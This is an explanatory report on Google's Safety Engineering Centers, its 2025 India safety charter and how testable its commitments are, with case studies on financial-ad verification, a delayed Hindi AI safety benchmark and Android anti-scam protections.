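# Safety engineering centres run by AI developers: what they do and how they relate to company safety commitments

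## What the centres are and what companies promise

A safety engineering centre is a named company site or hub of teams whose stated job is to build protections for users and computer systems or to show those protections to outsiders. The clearest examples are the four Google Safety Engineering Centers (GSECs). The Munich centre works on privacy, Dublin on harmful content, Málaga on cybersecurity, and Hyderabad on several areas, including online fraud and AI. All four are ordinary parts of Google, and the company alone decides which offices carry the name.

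Companies also make written promises about safety. A safety charter is a public document that states a company's safety aims and the work meant to serve them. It is not a contract or a law. Google published one for India in June 2025. In *Google's Safety Charter for India's AI-led Transformation*, Google vice-presidents Adkins and Lobana (2025) described the Hyderabad centre as the charter's "operational heart", where its commitments turn into "tangible solutions".

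A commitment is a statement of what a company will do. Outsiders can test it when it names an action, an owner, a date and a measure, but few of the promises around the centres name all four. Google came close in *A global hub for privacy engineering, in the heart of Europe*, the May 2019 post that opened the Munich centre, where it promised to double its privacy engineers in the city to more than 200 by the end of that year. Google's Munich management is the obvious owner of that promise. By contrast, "operational heart" has no number or deadline, so nobody could show that Google had missed it.

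### One word for three kinds of work

"Safety" covers three jobs in this field. The most visible is protecting people who use a company's products by warning them about scams, removing child abuse material and giving them settings that limit what the company records about them. The second is securing computer systems by finding malicious software, tracking the people who write it and fixing the vulnerabilities they exploit. The third is preventing harm from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Such a model might help somebody build a weapon or might break into a network on its own, so this work is mostly testing models and restricting what they can do.

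User protection and system security overlap a good deal, since a stolen password is a problem for both. Google's post announcing the opening of its Málaga site uses "safety" and "security" interchangeably. The summary line calls the site the "Google Security Engineering Center", and the text below calls it the Safety Engineering Center.

Work on frontier models is much further from what the centres do, and "AI safety" on a GSEC page usually doesn't refer to it. On its page for the Hyderabad centre, Google lists "advancing AI safely and responsibly" as one of three areas of work. Under that heading it describes its SAIF framework, which guides security measures for AI applications and the management of model risk, and the growth in Asia of the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group. Most of that is computer security applied to AI products. Google has kept at least part of its work on the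 risks of new models elsewhere. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) described a responsibility team of about 90 people inside Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, that was due to move to the global affairs department in early September.

### The four centres

Google opened the first of these centres in Munich on 14 May 2019, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced it. The centre's engineers build privacy and security tools for Google products everywhere. *Taking on privacy and security engineering in Munich*, the centre's current web page, gives a staff of "300+" engineers. In 2019 the promise was more than 200 privacy engineers, but the current figure includes engineers who work on privacy and security together, so part of the apparent growth may come from a wider definition.

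Much of the work Google credits to Munich predates the centre. Engineers in the city had already built the Google Account pages, where users review their privacy settings, and more than 20 million people were visiting those pages every day in 2019. Munich teams had also built password and cookie controls for the Chrome browser. Li's *Google opens Safety Engineering Center in Munich to lead global privacy initiatives* noted at the time that staff there were "already responsible" for the account tools. Google had kept an office in Munich since 2007 and employed more than 750 people there. When it opened the centre in May 2019, it gave an existing group a name and planned to expand it rapidly.

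Amanda Storey, a director of trust and safety at Google, announced the Dublin centre on 27 January 2021. (Trust and safety staff write and enforce the rules on what users may post.) Storey (2021), in *Google Ireland announce partnership with the IRC*, said the centre would be a regional hub for specialists working against illegal and harmful content, and a place to show regulators, policymakers and researchers how that work is done. It started online because of Covid restrictions, with a physical site planned at Google's European headquarters.

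Storey also wrote that Dublin was "already a hub" for these teams. Google did not comment on whether the new name would bring new jobs, according to The Irish Times' *More jobs expected as Google sets up safety engineering centre locally*. At the time, the company employed 8,000 people in Ireland, including contractors. Google's *Taking on content responsibility in Dublin* now describes the team as "hundreds" of analysts, engineers, policy experts and researchers, though this wording may also cover people at other GSECs. Google's *GSEC Dublin*, a review of the centre's first two years, reports nearly 100 public and private engagements, on subjects from election integrity to child abuse material, and events in more than a dozen European countries.

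The Málaga centre grew around VirusTotal, a small company founded by Bernardo Quintero that scans suspicious files and keeps a huge store of malware (malicious software). Google bought it in 2012 and announced a "centre of excellence for cybersecurity" in the city in February 2021. *Google to open a centre of excellence for cybersecurity in Malaga*, from Invest in Spain, the Spanish government's investment agency, gave the centre's size as 2,500 square metres and did not use the GSEC name. The building was formerly military, and *Google To Open A Cybersecurity 'Centre Of Excellence' In Malaga* (King, 2021) reported that 40 VirusTotal engineers would be moving there from the University of Málaga as its first occupants.

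The project had become a GSEC by October 2022, when *In Madrid, a pitch for "open security"*, by Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker (2022), said that Google was working with its VirusTotal team to launch the centre. Walker announced the opening on 29 November 2023. *New cybersecurity center in Málaga will help build a safer Europe* (Walker, 2023) said the centre would work on research and tools against cyberattacks and provide a training space for officials, businesses, jobseekers and schools. Voice of Nigeria's *Google opens new cybersecurity centre in Spain* put the capacity at up to 100 people, including staff from Mandiant, Google's threat-intelligence business. Google's *Taking on cybersecurity in Málaga* does not say how many people work there, but four of the eight people it profiles have VirusTotal in their job titles.

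Hyderabad is the only GSEC outside Europe. Google promised India a centre in October 2024, in *Making investments in Online Safety, Skill Development and Green Energy*, but did not name the city. Indian states then competed for it, The New Indian reported. Telangana's chief minister, A. Revanth Reddy, and its industries and IT minister, D. Sridhar Babu, had already pressed the state's case at Google's headquarters that August, according to a state press release that NDTV carried when Telangana and Google signed a partnership in December. In Hyderabad, the state capital, Google was also already building its biggest office outside its global headquarters.

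Reddy and Babu opened the centre on 18 June 2025. Its remit is the widest of the four: protecting users from online fraud, securing business and government systems, and building AI responsibly. News On AIR's *Google opens first Asia-Pacific Safety Engineering Centre in Telangana* (2025) reported that a Google spokesperson, Gouri Juneja, promised "dedicated teams" for this work. Google's own page describes only a team of "engineering leadership" from its existing security, privacy, trust and safety, and cloud security groups across India. The seven people on the page include Adkins, a vice-president for security engineering, and Jyoti Prakash, the head of security sales for India. Dedicated teams may well work under these leaders, but Google has not published the size of either group.

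### Sites that do similar work under other names

The Telangana government and Google have given different counts of these centres. In a December 2024 press release, the state described the Hyderabad centre as the second in the Asia-Pacific region, after Tokyo, and the fifth in the world. Six months later, Google called it the first in the region and the fourth in the world.

Google opened a cybersecurity centre on 7 March 2024 inside its existing office in the Roppongi district of Tokyo. The Japan Times (2024) described its work as policy discussion, education and support for research with Japanese institutions, all of which the Málaga centre also does. Google calls it a Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, nearly the same name the Málaga centre first had. The four staff members in Google's *Strengthening cybersecurity in Japan and the Asia-Pacific region* are two people from government affairs,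 a brand marketing manager and an analyst from Google Cloud.

Singapore received another centre of excellence in February 2026, for AI and security. In *Expanding our AI investments in Singapore*, King (2026), who runs Google's business there, promised an expanded team of research scientists, data scientists and security engineers to study emerging threats, including those from agentic AI (software that takes actions for its user). On that description, the Singapore site does more engineering than the one in Tokyo and arguably more than the one in Dublin, yet it is not a GSEC, so the label is a poor guide to the work done at a centre.

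Google does not appear to have opened, closed or renamed a GSEC since the middle of 2026, and its pages for Munich and Dublin were still online late in the year. Google's *Building the safety foundations for India’s agentic future* (2026), a blog post published in July as a sequel to its Indian charter, lists new security tools and university partnerships but does not mention the Hyderabad centre. The omission is strange because Google had called the centre the charter's operational heart a year earlier. However, a single blog post is weak evidence, and the centre may have contributed to any of that work.

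No other large AI developer seems to run a network of sites under a comparable name. The nearest recent venture is a planned joint standards body for AI safety. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that the three companies planned to set it up, without government oversight, by early 2027. It would be a separate organisation that writes standards, and nobody has suggested that it would build protections for users.

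### Why a company opens a named centre

A practical reason for the centres is that good privacy engineers and malware analysts are scarce, so it makes sense to gather them near the people who have the problem and the officials who write the rules. Munich fits this well. Pichai argued in 2019 that Germany in many ways reflects how Europeans think about privacy, and Google set a hiring target for the city. In Málaga, where VirusTotal began, the company moved a team from university premises into a building with room for it to more than double. The case for Dublin is that regulators need somewhere secure to look at systems full of confidential user data. Fraud in India often runs through local payment systems and languages, which a team in California would be slow to understand.

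A more sceptical explanation is that Google relabels existing offices because the new label is politically useful. The timing gives this explanation some support. An Associated Press report in Business Standard, *Google opens German centre to improve data privacy* (2019), presented the Munich opening as Google's latest move to "beef up its data protection credentials" while scrutiny of tech companies grew. In Big Brother Watch's *Forbes* (2019), the British privacy group's director, Silkie Carlo, responded to the same news by saying that tech giants "too often deliver PR exercises rather than substantive change". NDTV noted that the Dublin announcement came while the European Union was proposing tough new rules for online platforms. Sharecast's *Google opens Dublin centre to tackle harmful content online* cited Reuters for the view that Google meant to ease regulators' concerns.

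Walker's 2022 speech is the strongest evidence for this view. He presented the Málaga centre while arguing against limits on market access and rules that would force companies to keep data inside a country, both of which would be bad for Google's business in Europe. With the Hyderabad centre, a chief minister secured an investment that other states had wanted. It also makes sense for an office to have a head of security sales on its team if part of its work is to win customers.

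The timing of a centre's opening does not show whether it was a real investment or a way to impress regulators, because a company that had made a real investment would also want regulators to notice it. Better evidence would be what changed when each centre opened, such as people hired, teams moved, or tools that no existing office would have built. Munich has the strongest case because of its hiring target, although the account and browser tools that predate the centre cannot count among its results. Málaga has a relocated team and a building. The question only partly applies to Dublin, since Google said from the start that the centre was partly meant to show its work to outsiders. Hyderabad has the widest remit but the least public evidence that the centre added anything new.

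The share of people with engineering titles among those Google profiles at each centre follows roughly the same order: four of seven in Munich, three of eight in Málaga, two of seven in Hyderabad and none of seven in Dublin. The profiles are on publicity pages, so they are evidence of how Google wants each centre to look but only weak evidence of who works there.

Firmer evidence would have to come from budgets and headcounts, but Google has released very little of either. It does not appear to have published a budget for any of the four centres. The Málaga centre was part of a $650 million plan for Spain that also paid for a group of cloud data centres and an undersea cable, and Invest in Spain gave no separate figure for the centre. Google announced €10 million alongside the Munich opening and $10 million alongside the Málaga opening, but this money was for grants to outside organisations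 and skills training, not for running the centres. The company gives a round minimum number of staff for Munich, "hundreds" for Dublin and no figure for Málaga or Hyderabad.

Google has disclosed such figures for a site with no safety label. *Google ramps up hiring for its Singapore engineering centre* (Cheong, 2026) reported that the company had hired more than 85 specialists in under six months for the first phase of that site. Google has not said how many people it hired for Hyderabad, which has been open for almost eighteen months.

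## How a safety charter is turned into engineering work

A charter has no effect on users until somebody writes code, hires reviewers or changes a rule. In a large software company, getting from the charter to a working safety feature and reporting on it usually takes eight steps. The charter states an aim, managers turn it into an internal policy, engineers turn the policy into a technical requirement, and somebody becomes the requirement's named owner. The owner's team builds a feature, checks it before launch and monitors it afterwards. The company may then publish a figure.

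Google Pay, the company's payment app, is a convenient example. In the India charter, Adkins and Lobana reported that the app had shown users 41 million warnings about payments that looked like scams. The aim is obvious enough: fewer people should send money to fraudsters. A policy then has to settle which payments count as suspicious, and whether the app should warn the user or block the payment. Engineers need something more exact, perhaps that the warning must appear before the user enters a PIN, and on no more than one honest payment in a thousand. (Google has not published its real requirement, so these details are only an illustration.)

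Much can go wrong when a charter is turned into engineering work. An aim can be so broad that no possible policy would conflict with it, and a policy can overlook a common type of fraud. A badly chosen requirement can encourage the wrong behaviour. For example, if it only limits false alarms, a team can meet it by hardly ever warning anyone. A requirement that nobody owns tends to be put off in favour of work that earns money. Having several owners can also cause delay, because each may expect the others to start. The finished feature may work only in English or only on expensive phones. Testers may try it only on last year's scams, or they may find a fault but be overruled because the company has already announced the launch date.

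Monitoring is hard because a company sees the frauds its system caught much more easily than the ones it missed, which turn up in bank complaints and police files, if anywhere. A published figure can therefore be accurate and still be weak evidence of how well the system protects people. Google's figure of 41 million warnings measures the system's activity, and nobody outside the company can tell from it how many people read the warning and kept their money.

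Outsiders mostly see the first step, which is a sensible aim, and the last, which is a very large number. They can easily assume that the six steps in between went well.

### What is in the India charter

The charter's three themes are the same as the Hyderabad centre's areas of work: online fraud, cybersecurity and responsible AI.

Under these themes, Adkins and Lobana describe 19 separate results or pieces of work, 11 of them about fraud. Twelve of the 19 are results or finished work, such as the Google Pay warnings, so most of the charter records what Google had already done. Five are continuing work, including cryptography research with the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras and the adversarial testing of Google's models. The other two are about future work. One is a campaign with the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre (I4C), a government body, to teach people about cybercrime,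 and the other is a $5 million grant to The Asia Foundation, a non-profit, to help pilot more than ten new cybersecurity clinics in the region, partly through Indian universities. Another reader might split the longer entries differently, but the proportions would stay about the same.

Google published it on the day the Hyderabad centre opened, so every result in it predates the centre, at least under that name. Engineers who now work under the centre's leaders may have built some of these products, but Google does not credit those engineers with any of the figures.

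The product figures also cover different places. Of the nine fraud entries about Google products, three are for India, three are explicitly global (one is that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware), and three have no stated location. Some figures also lack a baseline. Adkins and Lobana write that Google's search engine now catches "20 times more scammy pages", but they don't give the year or system they are comparing it with.

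Few of the 19 entries give dates, owners or targets. Three have dates, two of which are in the past. The third is for the I4C campaign, which was to run "over the next couple of months". Three entries name a part of Google. One names its Project Zero security researchers, working with Google DeepMind, another names Mandiant, and the third names its charitable arm, Google.org. Only the entry on the clinics sets a numerical target for future work, and it gives no deadline. No entry combines an action, an owner, a date and a measure, and none names the Hyderabad centre as an owner.

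### The rule for financial advertisers

One entry in the charter is the rule that anyone advertising financial services in India must show that they meet local regulations. This entry can be traced in much more detail than the others because Google had published most of how the rule works years earlier.

The rule dates from 2022, when India had a problem with illegal lending apps. These lenders often found customers through ads on Facebook and Google, according to BusinessLIVE's *Google tweaks ad policy in India to rein in illegal lending apps* (2022). On 16 August, Google announced in *Expanding our efforts to fight fraudulent financial ads in India* (Jain, 2022) that financial advertisers would have to prove that an Indian regulator had authorised them or that they were exempt. From 17 October, advertisers who had not completed this check would no longer be able to promote financial services.

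That commitment is much better than anything in the charter because it has an action, a date and a penalty. Jain's group is probably responsible for it. Anyone could have checked whether Google kept it by trying to place a loan ad on 18 October. But Jain did not give a measure of whether the rule reduced fraud.

Google requires an account to hold a certificate before it can show financial ads in India. To get one, most advertisers first apply to G2, an outside company that checks that a regulator has licensed them. The business details they give must exactly match the regulator's records. G2 then issues a code, the advertiser enters it in a form, and Google adds the certificate to the account. The rule also covers companies that don't sell financial services but want to reach people looking for such services.

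G2 has exceptions, mostly for practical reasons. Government bodies apply to Google directly, as do resellers, affiliates and marketing agencies if a verified advertiser vouches for them. The check on an agency is therefore only as reliable as the advertiser vouching for it. In 2024 Google was also exempting accounts on two of its other ad-buying systems, Authorized Buyers and Display & Video 360.

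Google had introduced the pre-launch check in the UK in September 2021, and then in Australia, Singapore and Taiwan. The system had already run elsewhere for about a year when it reached India. Google does not appear to have published what it learned from those countries, but it evidently thought the rule worth keeping, since its *Financial Services Verification* covered 17 countries and territories by April 2025.

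Google also reviews individual ads. By the end of 2025, it was checking most ads in its main search format when advertisers submitted them, according to PPC Land's *Google's 2025 Ads Safety Report*. It then monitors advertisers and can withdraw a certificate if the advertiser lied, broke the ad policy or drew a warning from a regulator. It may also ask advertisers to renew their verification.

A determined fraudster can still get past a check on documents. *Scammer bypasses Google search as verified advertiser*, published by Which?, reported that Google had verified a rogue advertiser in the UK under the name "Vodafone Finance Management", which somebody had registered at Companies House to look like a Vodafone subsidiary. The case involved Google's general identity check, not its financial one, but the financial check also relies on matching names to a public register.

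Google gave no figure for how much the financial rule reduced fraudulent ads, and no separate number for financial ads. Adkins and Lobana wrote that in 2024 Google removed 247 million ads and suspended 2.9 million accounts. They then gave the financial rule as an example and added that it had "dramatically reduced fraudulent financial ads". The 247 million ads covered every kind of violation in India. Deccan Chronicle's *Google Suspends 2.9 Million Advertiser Accounts in India, Removes 247.4 Million Ads* listed the most common kinds as financial services, trademarks, abuse of the ad network, personalised ads, and gambling and games.

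We can't tell from the next year's totals whether the problem got better or worse. In 2025 Google removed 483.7 million ads in India, nearly twice as many as the year before, and suspended 1.7 million accounts, about 40% fewer, according to Business Today's *Google's AI blocked nearly half a billion harmful ads in India* (2026). Fraudsters may have placed more ads, or Google's Gemini models may have caught more of them. Suspensions may have fallen because there were fewer bad advertisers or because Google was more lenient.

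Google has published a more useful statistic about another kind of scam. In 2024 it assembled more than 100 experts to deal with scam ads that used AI-generated likenesses of public figures. It changed its policy and permanently suspended more than 700,000 accounts. Reports of these ads then fell by 90%, according to Outlook Business' *Google Suspends 2.9 Million Indian Ads Accounts, Removes 247 Million Ads*. Reports are an imperfect measure because many victims never file one, but this statistic does show how reports of a specific kind of scam changed. A similar comparison for financial ads in India, before and after October 2022, would do much to support the word "dramatically".

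In March 2025, India's securities regulator, SEBI (the Securities and Exchange Board of India), gave the firms it regulates until 30 April to update the contact details that platforms such as Google and Meta would use to verify them as advertisers, according to Outlook Business' *Sebi Asks Mkt Entities to Use Registered Contact Details For Advertising*. That November, SEBI (2025) was still urging social media platforms and search engines to let only registered entities advertise investments. Its letter suggests that SEBI thought the problem remained after three years of Google's rule, but it was addressed to the whole industry and doesn't prove that the rule had failed.

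SEBI also asked app stores to label genuine trading apps. By March 2026 Google had agreed to do so, according to The Express Tribune's *Google to label verified investment apps in India amid scam crackdown* (2026). The charter does not mention this label. The regulator's request led to the feature in about four months, which suggests that charters are only one source of safety work and possibly not the main one.

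Even a perfect ad rule would leave other routes open for fraud. In June and July 2026, three people in Hyderabad complained to the police that they had lost money through fake trading apps from Google's app store. One of them, a 69-year-old man, said he first saw the scheme in a social media ad and lost about 2.4 million rupees. ThePrint's *Hyderabad police name Google India “Head” as co-accused* (2026) reported their claim that Google's app review and ad checks had failed. These are allegations, and the police were still trying to establish what the apps were.

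### The Hindi safety benchmark

The second example is a promise that Google added later. In November 2025, Google's vice-president for privacy, safety and security announced that the company was working on a Hindi version of the AILuminate benchmark (Kotsovinos, 2025, *Protecting vulnerable audiences is at the heart of AI Safety efforts*). Google's partners are MLCommons, the industry consortium that runs the benchmark, and the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at IIT Madras.

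A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a method for grading the answers. AILuminate's testers send a chat model thousands of prompts in 12 hazard categories and count how often its responses break the rules. Each language has more than 24,000 prompts. Half are public, so that developers can practise on them, and MLCommons keeps the other half private for the official test. A Hindi version matters because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may well answer it in Hindi. The charter's own entry on Indian languages describes testing in 29 languages to make Google's models more accurate and effective, rather than to make them refuse dangerous requests.

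As far as outsiders can tell, Google has not delivered the Hindi benchmark. MLCommons listed it as "in development" in November 2025 and still did in June 2026, when it had published results only for English and French. Neither organisation appears to have announced a release since.

The delay began before Google's announcement. When MLCommons launched the English version in December 2024, it promised French, Chinese and Hindi versions for early 2025, AIwire (2024) reported. It released the French version in February, but by then it had postponed the Chinese and Hindi versions to "later this year", according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). In May it brought in Nasscom, India's IT industry association, to work on Hindi standards, as Deccan Herald's *MLCommons partners with NASSCOM to bring global AI reliability benchmarks to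 India* (2025) noted. Google's announcement came six months later and included no date.

MLCommons missed a date it had set for its project. Anyone can see the delay only because MLCommons set dates, so the delay should not count against it in a comparison with Google, which set no date and therefore cannot be late.

Some of the work predates Google's announcement. Tattle Civic Tech's *AI Safety Benchmark Datasets in Hindi* (2024) described a pilot of 2,000 Hindi prompts the group had written for MLCommons. The prompts covered two kinds of hazard, and a full language version has about twelve times as many.

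Work has continued. MLCommons' *Expanding AILuminate* described research on Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean, Japanese and other languages, with a pilot set of more than 7,000 prompts that combine text and images. The developers write these prompts for each culture instead of translating them from English, and native speakers check them. Two of the three research leads are from Google DeepMind and the third is from Microsoft. The research is broader than the text-only Hindi test that MLCommons first promised, which may partly explain the delay.

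The project has an aim and a partly built product, but its weak point is probably the lack of a clear owner. MLCommons, Google, CeRAI and Nasscom are all publicly associated with Hindi work, but none of them has publicly taken responsibility for finishing it. Google has not linked the project to the Hyderabad centre. CeRAI is not fully independent of Google, which gave it $1 million as its first platinum member, according to The Times of India's *IIT Madras opens 'Centre for Responsible AI', Google joins onboard as member* (2023).

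Other groups have been filling the gap. Google Cloud supported *Indic LLM-Arena*, a public leaderboard from AI4Bharat, another IIT Madras group, where people compare models on Indian languages, local context and safety. It is useful, but users choose their own questions, so it won't test 12 hazards systematically. Nasscom has also planned a benchmark, starting with Hindi, though MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Nasscom Plans Benchmark for AI Models in Indian Languages* described it mainly as a test of how well models perform.

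The need for a shared test has since grown. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, organisers launched voluntary commitments for developers of frontier models, including one to evaluate models in several languages. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, welcomed this commitment but noted that it is not binding. Without a common Hindi benchmark, each developer can choose its own test to meet it.

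### What Google reported afterwards

Google has published two follow-up posts that cover much of the same ground as the charter. Kotsovinos's November 2025 post does not mention the charter or the Hyderabad centre. Google wrote the July 2026 post mainly for software developers. The table compares some of the charter's entries with both posts.

| Charter entry, June 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
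|---|---|---|
| DigiKavach fraud-awareness campaign: 177 million people reached | More than 250 million | Not mentioned |
| Google Pay: 41 million scam warnings in total | More than 1 million a week | Not mentioned |
| SynthID watermark: on more than 10 billion items | Early access to the detector for publishers and researchers | Not mentioned |
| AI agent finds a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program | Launch of CodeMender, an agent that also repairs flaws | CodeMender again, with no count of repairs |
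| Cryptography research with IIT Madras | Benchmark, data and AI security work with IIT Madras | New study of cryptography in firmware |
| Awareness campaign with I4C | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| More than ten cybersecurity clinics | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Most of the entries that Google updated with numbers give running totals, which can only go up. Its count of blocked app installations in India rose from nearly 60 million to more than 115 million. For Google Pay, it switched from a total of 41 million warnings to a weekly rate, so readers can't tell whether warnings became more frequent unless they know what period the total covered.

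Google did not mention the charter's two entries about future work again in these posts. The I4C campaign may have gone ahead as planned, perhaps as part of DigiKavach, and The Asia Foundation may have opened every clinic. A developer conference post would be an odd place to report on either, but Google does not seem to have reviewed the charter anywhere else to record what it had finished.

In July, Google also did not report on two projects that Kotsovinos had announced in November: an online-safety course for teachers and parents that would reach India in December 2025, and a plan to train around 500 startups in building AI agents. These promises were more specific than most of the charter, since one had a date and the other a number. Google did not report on the Hindi benchmark either. Instead, it announced a security agent called Sec-Gemini v3, an open-source tool for isolating AI agents,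 and research with IIT Delhi on detecting scams early. All of this may be good work, but each post announces new projects without first accounting for the earlier ones.

### A version that outsiders could test

The charter's sentence about financial ads, that the rule "has dramatically reduced" fraudulent ones, could become a commitment like this:

> By 31 December 2027, Google's ads privacy and safety team will halve the share of financial-ad views in India that go to ads from unlicensed or impostor advertisers, compared with the first quarter of 2027. An outside auditor will measure this share every quarter by checking a random sample of ads against regulators' registers, and Google will publish every result.

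Halving is an arbitrary target, and Google would know better than anyone what is realistic. The other details matter more. A share is better than a count of removed ads because better detection raises the count even when users are safer. Counting views gives more weight to an ad that a million people saw than to one that nobody saw. A random sample of the ads that ran includes the ones Google's system missed, which a tally of removals leaves out. The word "impostor" is there because of cases like the false Vodafone subsidiary, where a real name on the register hid a business that was not what it seemed. A promise to publish every result stops the company from withholding results after a bad quarter.

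Companies often reply that threats change too fast for fixed targets. Jain made a milder version of this point in 2022, writing that Google's policies and enforcement evolve along with the digital world. The argument has some merit, because a team with a rigid target for blocking one kind of scam might keep working on it after criminals had moved on to another. Kotsovinos listed voice cloning, screen-sharing fraud and "digital arrest", in which criminals pose as police officers, among the tactics now common in India. When the fake public figures appeared in 2024, Google needed to be free to move 100 people onto the problem.

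That argument is a good reason to keep the method flexible, but only a weak reason to avoid committing to a specific result. The commitment above would leave Google free to change its forms, models and staffing every week. Google also measured a 90% fall in a new type of scam ad within a year, so a changing threat can be measured.

The measure can also become stricter as models improve. AILuminate sets its middle grades by comparing each model with a reference system. A model earns "Good" if it produces between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many bad responses as the reference. Only the top grade has a fixed limit, fewer than 0.1% bad responses. MLCommons can therefore raise the standard for the middle grades by choosing a safer reference. Grades from different years may then not be comparable, so it would also have to publish the raw rates.

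Much of what Google promised in India doesn't depend on what scammers do. For example, Google could have set dates for a university to open a cybersecurity clinic and for researchers to finish a set of Hindi test prompts.

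## Protecting phone users from scams

Google's figure for blocked app installations in India counts those blocked by Google Play Protect, the malware scanner on most Android phones. Google added the blocking feature to counter a fraud in which a criminal persuades someone to install an app that reads one-time passwords. Banks text these codes to customers to check that the person making a payment has the customer's phone. A criminal who can read the codes remotely can pass that check without having the phone.

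The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On The Prevalence Of Malware Scams Affecting Android Users* described how the fraud worked in at least 128 cases between February and mid-April 2025. The victim responds to a Facebook or TikTok advertisement and leaves contact details. A scammer then writes on WhatsApp, asks for a small deposit and sends a link to a payment page, where the victim enters a card number or bank login that the page captures. The payment seems to fail, and the scammer sends an Android app file over WhatsApp, supposedly to fix the problem. Once the victim installs the app, the scammer can control the phone remotely and read verification codes as they arrive, then use them with the stolen card or bank details to spend the victim's money.

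### How the block works

These victims installed apps from outside the phone's official app store, which is known as sideloading. Google blocks some sideloaded apps through a feature it calls enhanced fraud protection, which it launched in Singapore in February 2024 with the government's cybersecurity agency.

Play Protect blocks the installation of an app if the file arrived through a web browser, a messaging app or a file manager and the app requests a sensitive permission. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (2024) listed four such permissions. Two let an app read stored text messages and receive new ones. A third gives it access to notifications, where codes sent by text also appear. The fourth is the accessibility service, which exists to help disabled people use their phones but also lets a malicious app spy on the screen. The user sees a message saying that the app ["can request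 access to sensitive data"](S18) and that this raises the risk of fraud.

An Android app must declare its permissions in its file, so Play Protect can apply this test before the app first runs. The test also works on new malware. Criminals can rewrite an app's code to hide it from a scanner that looks for known patterns, but an app that requests none of the four permissions has no easy way to read the codes.

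Google concentrated on sideloading because most of the fraud malware it studied was installed that way. In its analysis of the major malware families that exploit these permissions, over 95% of installations came from browsers, messaging apps and file managers. This figure does not show what share of sideloaded apps are malware, which could be tiny. According to Google, the block covered 185 markets and more than 2.8 billion devices by the end of 2025.

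### Why a block replaced a warning

Play Protect already warned users about some harmful apps, but warnings work badly against this fraud because the scammer can prepare the victim for them. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore said criminals use urgency or the promise of money to persuade people to ignore warnings and disable safeguards. Someone who thinks an app will fix a failed payment may mistake the warning for another technical problem, and the scammer can tell them to continue. Neither Google nor the agency said how many people ignored the warnings.

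A block removes the option to continue, but users can still turn Play Protect off. The Singapore police found that scammers had guided some victims through doing so. Google responded by locking the switch during calls, a change it developed with the police and Singapore's media regulator, Techgoondu reported in 2024. The lock now works worldwide, and Google said it also covers voice and video calls in popular third-party apps. If Play Protect is off, Chrome reminds the user to turn it back on.

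Google later restricted other risky actions during calls with people outside the user's contacts. Kleidermacher (2025), in *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2025*, wrote that phones with Android 16 would stop users from sideloading an app for the first time or granting accessibility access during such a call.

All of these measures work only if there is a call. In the cases the Singapore police described, the scammers contacted victims by WhatsApp message, and a victim following written instructions can turn Play Protect off at any time. The police were still warning about this months after Google announced the lock.

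### Alerts during calls

Google also offers Scam Detection, a feature on its Pixel phones that analyses what a caller says and alerts the user during the call if it finds conversational patterns typical of scams. It uses Gemini Nano, an AI model small enough to run on the phone itself. Kotsovinos wrote that the feature does not record audio or send data to Google. It is off by default, works only on calls from unknown numbers and plays a beep so that both people know it is on.

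These limits make sense for software that listens to private conversations, but they reduce the number of people it protects. The people who turn it on probably already worry about scams.

Another alert warns about screen sharing, which lets a scammer watch as the victim opens a banking app. It appears when a user opens a participating financial app while sharing their screen on a call with a number outside their contacts. One tap ends the call and the sharing. To continue, the user must wait 30 seconds. Google's *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps* says this pause helps break the scammer's "spell". Google began the pilot in the UK with Monzo, NatWest and Revolut, and later extended it to Brazil, India and the United States. The Indian pilot covers Google Pay, Navi and Paytm.

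Google's choice of a warning is reasonable, since a customer may have an honest reason to share their screen with someone whose number they haven't saved. The delay also makes it harder for a scammer to rush the victim past the message.

In 2026 Google added protections against fake bank calls and stolen one-time passwords. According to Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026), when a call appears to come from a participating bank, Android checks with the bank's app and ends the call if the bank isn't really calling. Android also now hides one-time passwords from most apps for three hours. If this works well, permission to read text messages will be much less useful to a thief. Google is also developing a check based on the phone's SIM card that would replace texted codes for signing in.

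### Which scams each protection can stop

| Protection | A scam it can stop | A scam it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Block on sideloaded apps | A scammer sends a code-stealing app over WhatsApp | The malicious app is in an official store |
| Lock on the Play Protect switch | A caller talks the victim through turning Play Protect off | The scammer sends the same instructions in writing |
| Scam Detection on calls | An unknown caller poses as a police officer and demands money | The victim has another brand of phone or never turned the feature on |
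| Screen-sharing alert | An unknown caller watches the victim open a participating banking app | The victim reads the details aloud, or the bank has not joined |
| Check on bank calls | A caller fakes the number of a participating bank | The caller uses an ordinary number and claims to be from the bank |

A scammer who used only WhatsApp messages to persuade someone to make an ordinary bank transfer would get past all five. The block would not have helped with the fake trading apps in the Hyderabad complaints, because the complainants said they got them from Google's own store.

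### How an accurate detector can block harmless apps

A detector that rarely makes mistakes can still block many more harmless apps than fraudulent ones if fraud is rare. The invented figures below show why. In both columns, the detector blocks 90% of fraudulent apps and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones.

| Invented example | Fraud is 1 in 1,000 installations | Fraud is 1 in 20 installations |
|---|---|---|
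| Attempted installations | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Fraudulent attempts | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Fraudulent attempts blocked | 900 | 45,000 |
| Harmless attempts blocked | 9,990 | 9,500 |
| Share of blocks that stop fraud | About 8% | About 83% |

In the middle column, the detector blocks about 11 harmless installations for every fraudulent one. It wrongly blocks only 1% of harmless apps, but there are 999 of those for every fraudulent app. The detector in the last column does better because fraud is more common among the apps it examines, not because it is more accurate.

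This is a good argument for the way Google designed its block. Fraud is presumably much more common among sideloaded apps that request permission to read text messages than among apps in general, so a detector that checks only those sideloaded apps should make fewer mistakes for each fraud it stops. Google reported 266 million blocked attempts in 2025 but does not appear to have published how many involved harmless apps, so nobody outside the company can work out the real proportion.

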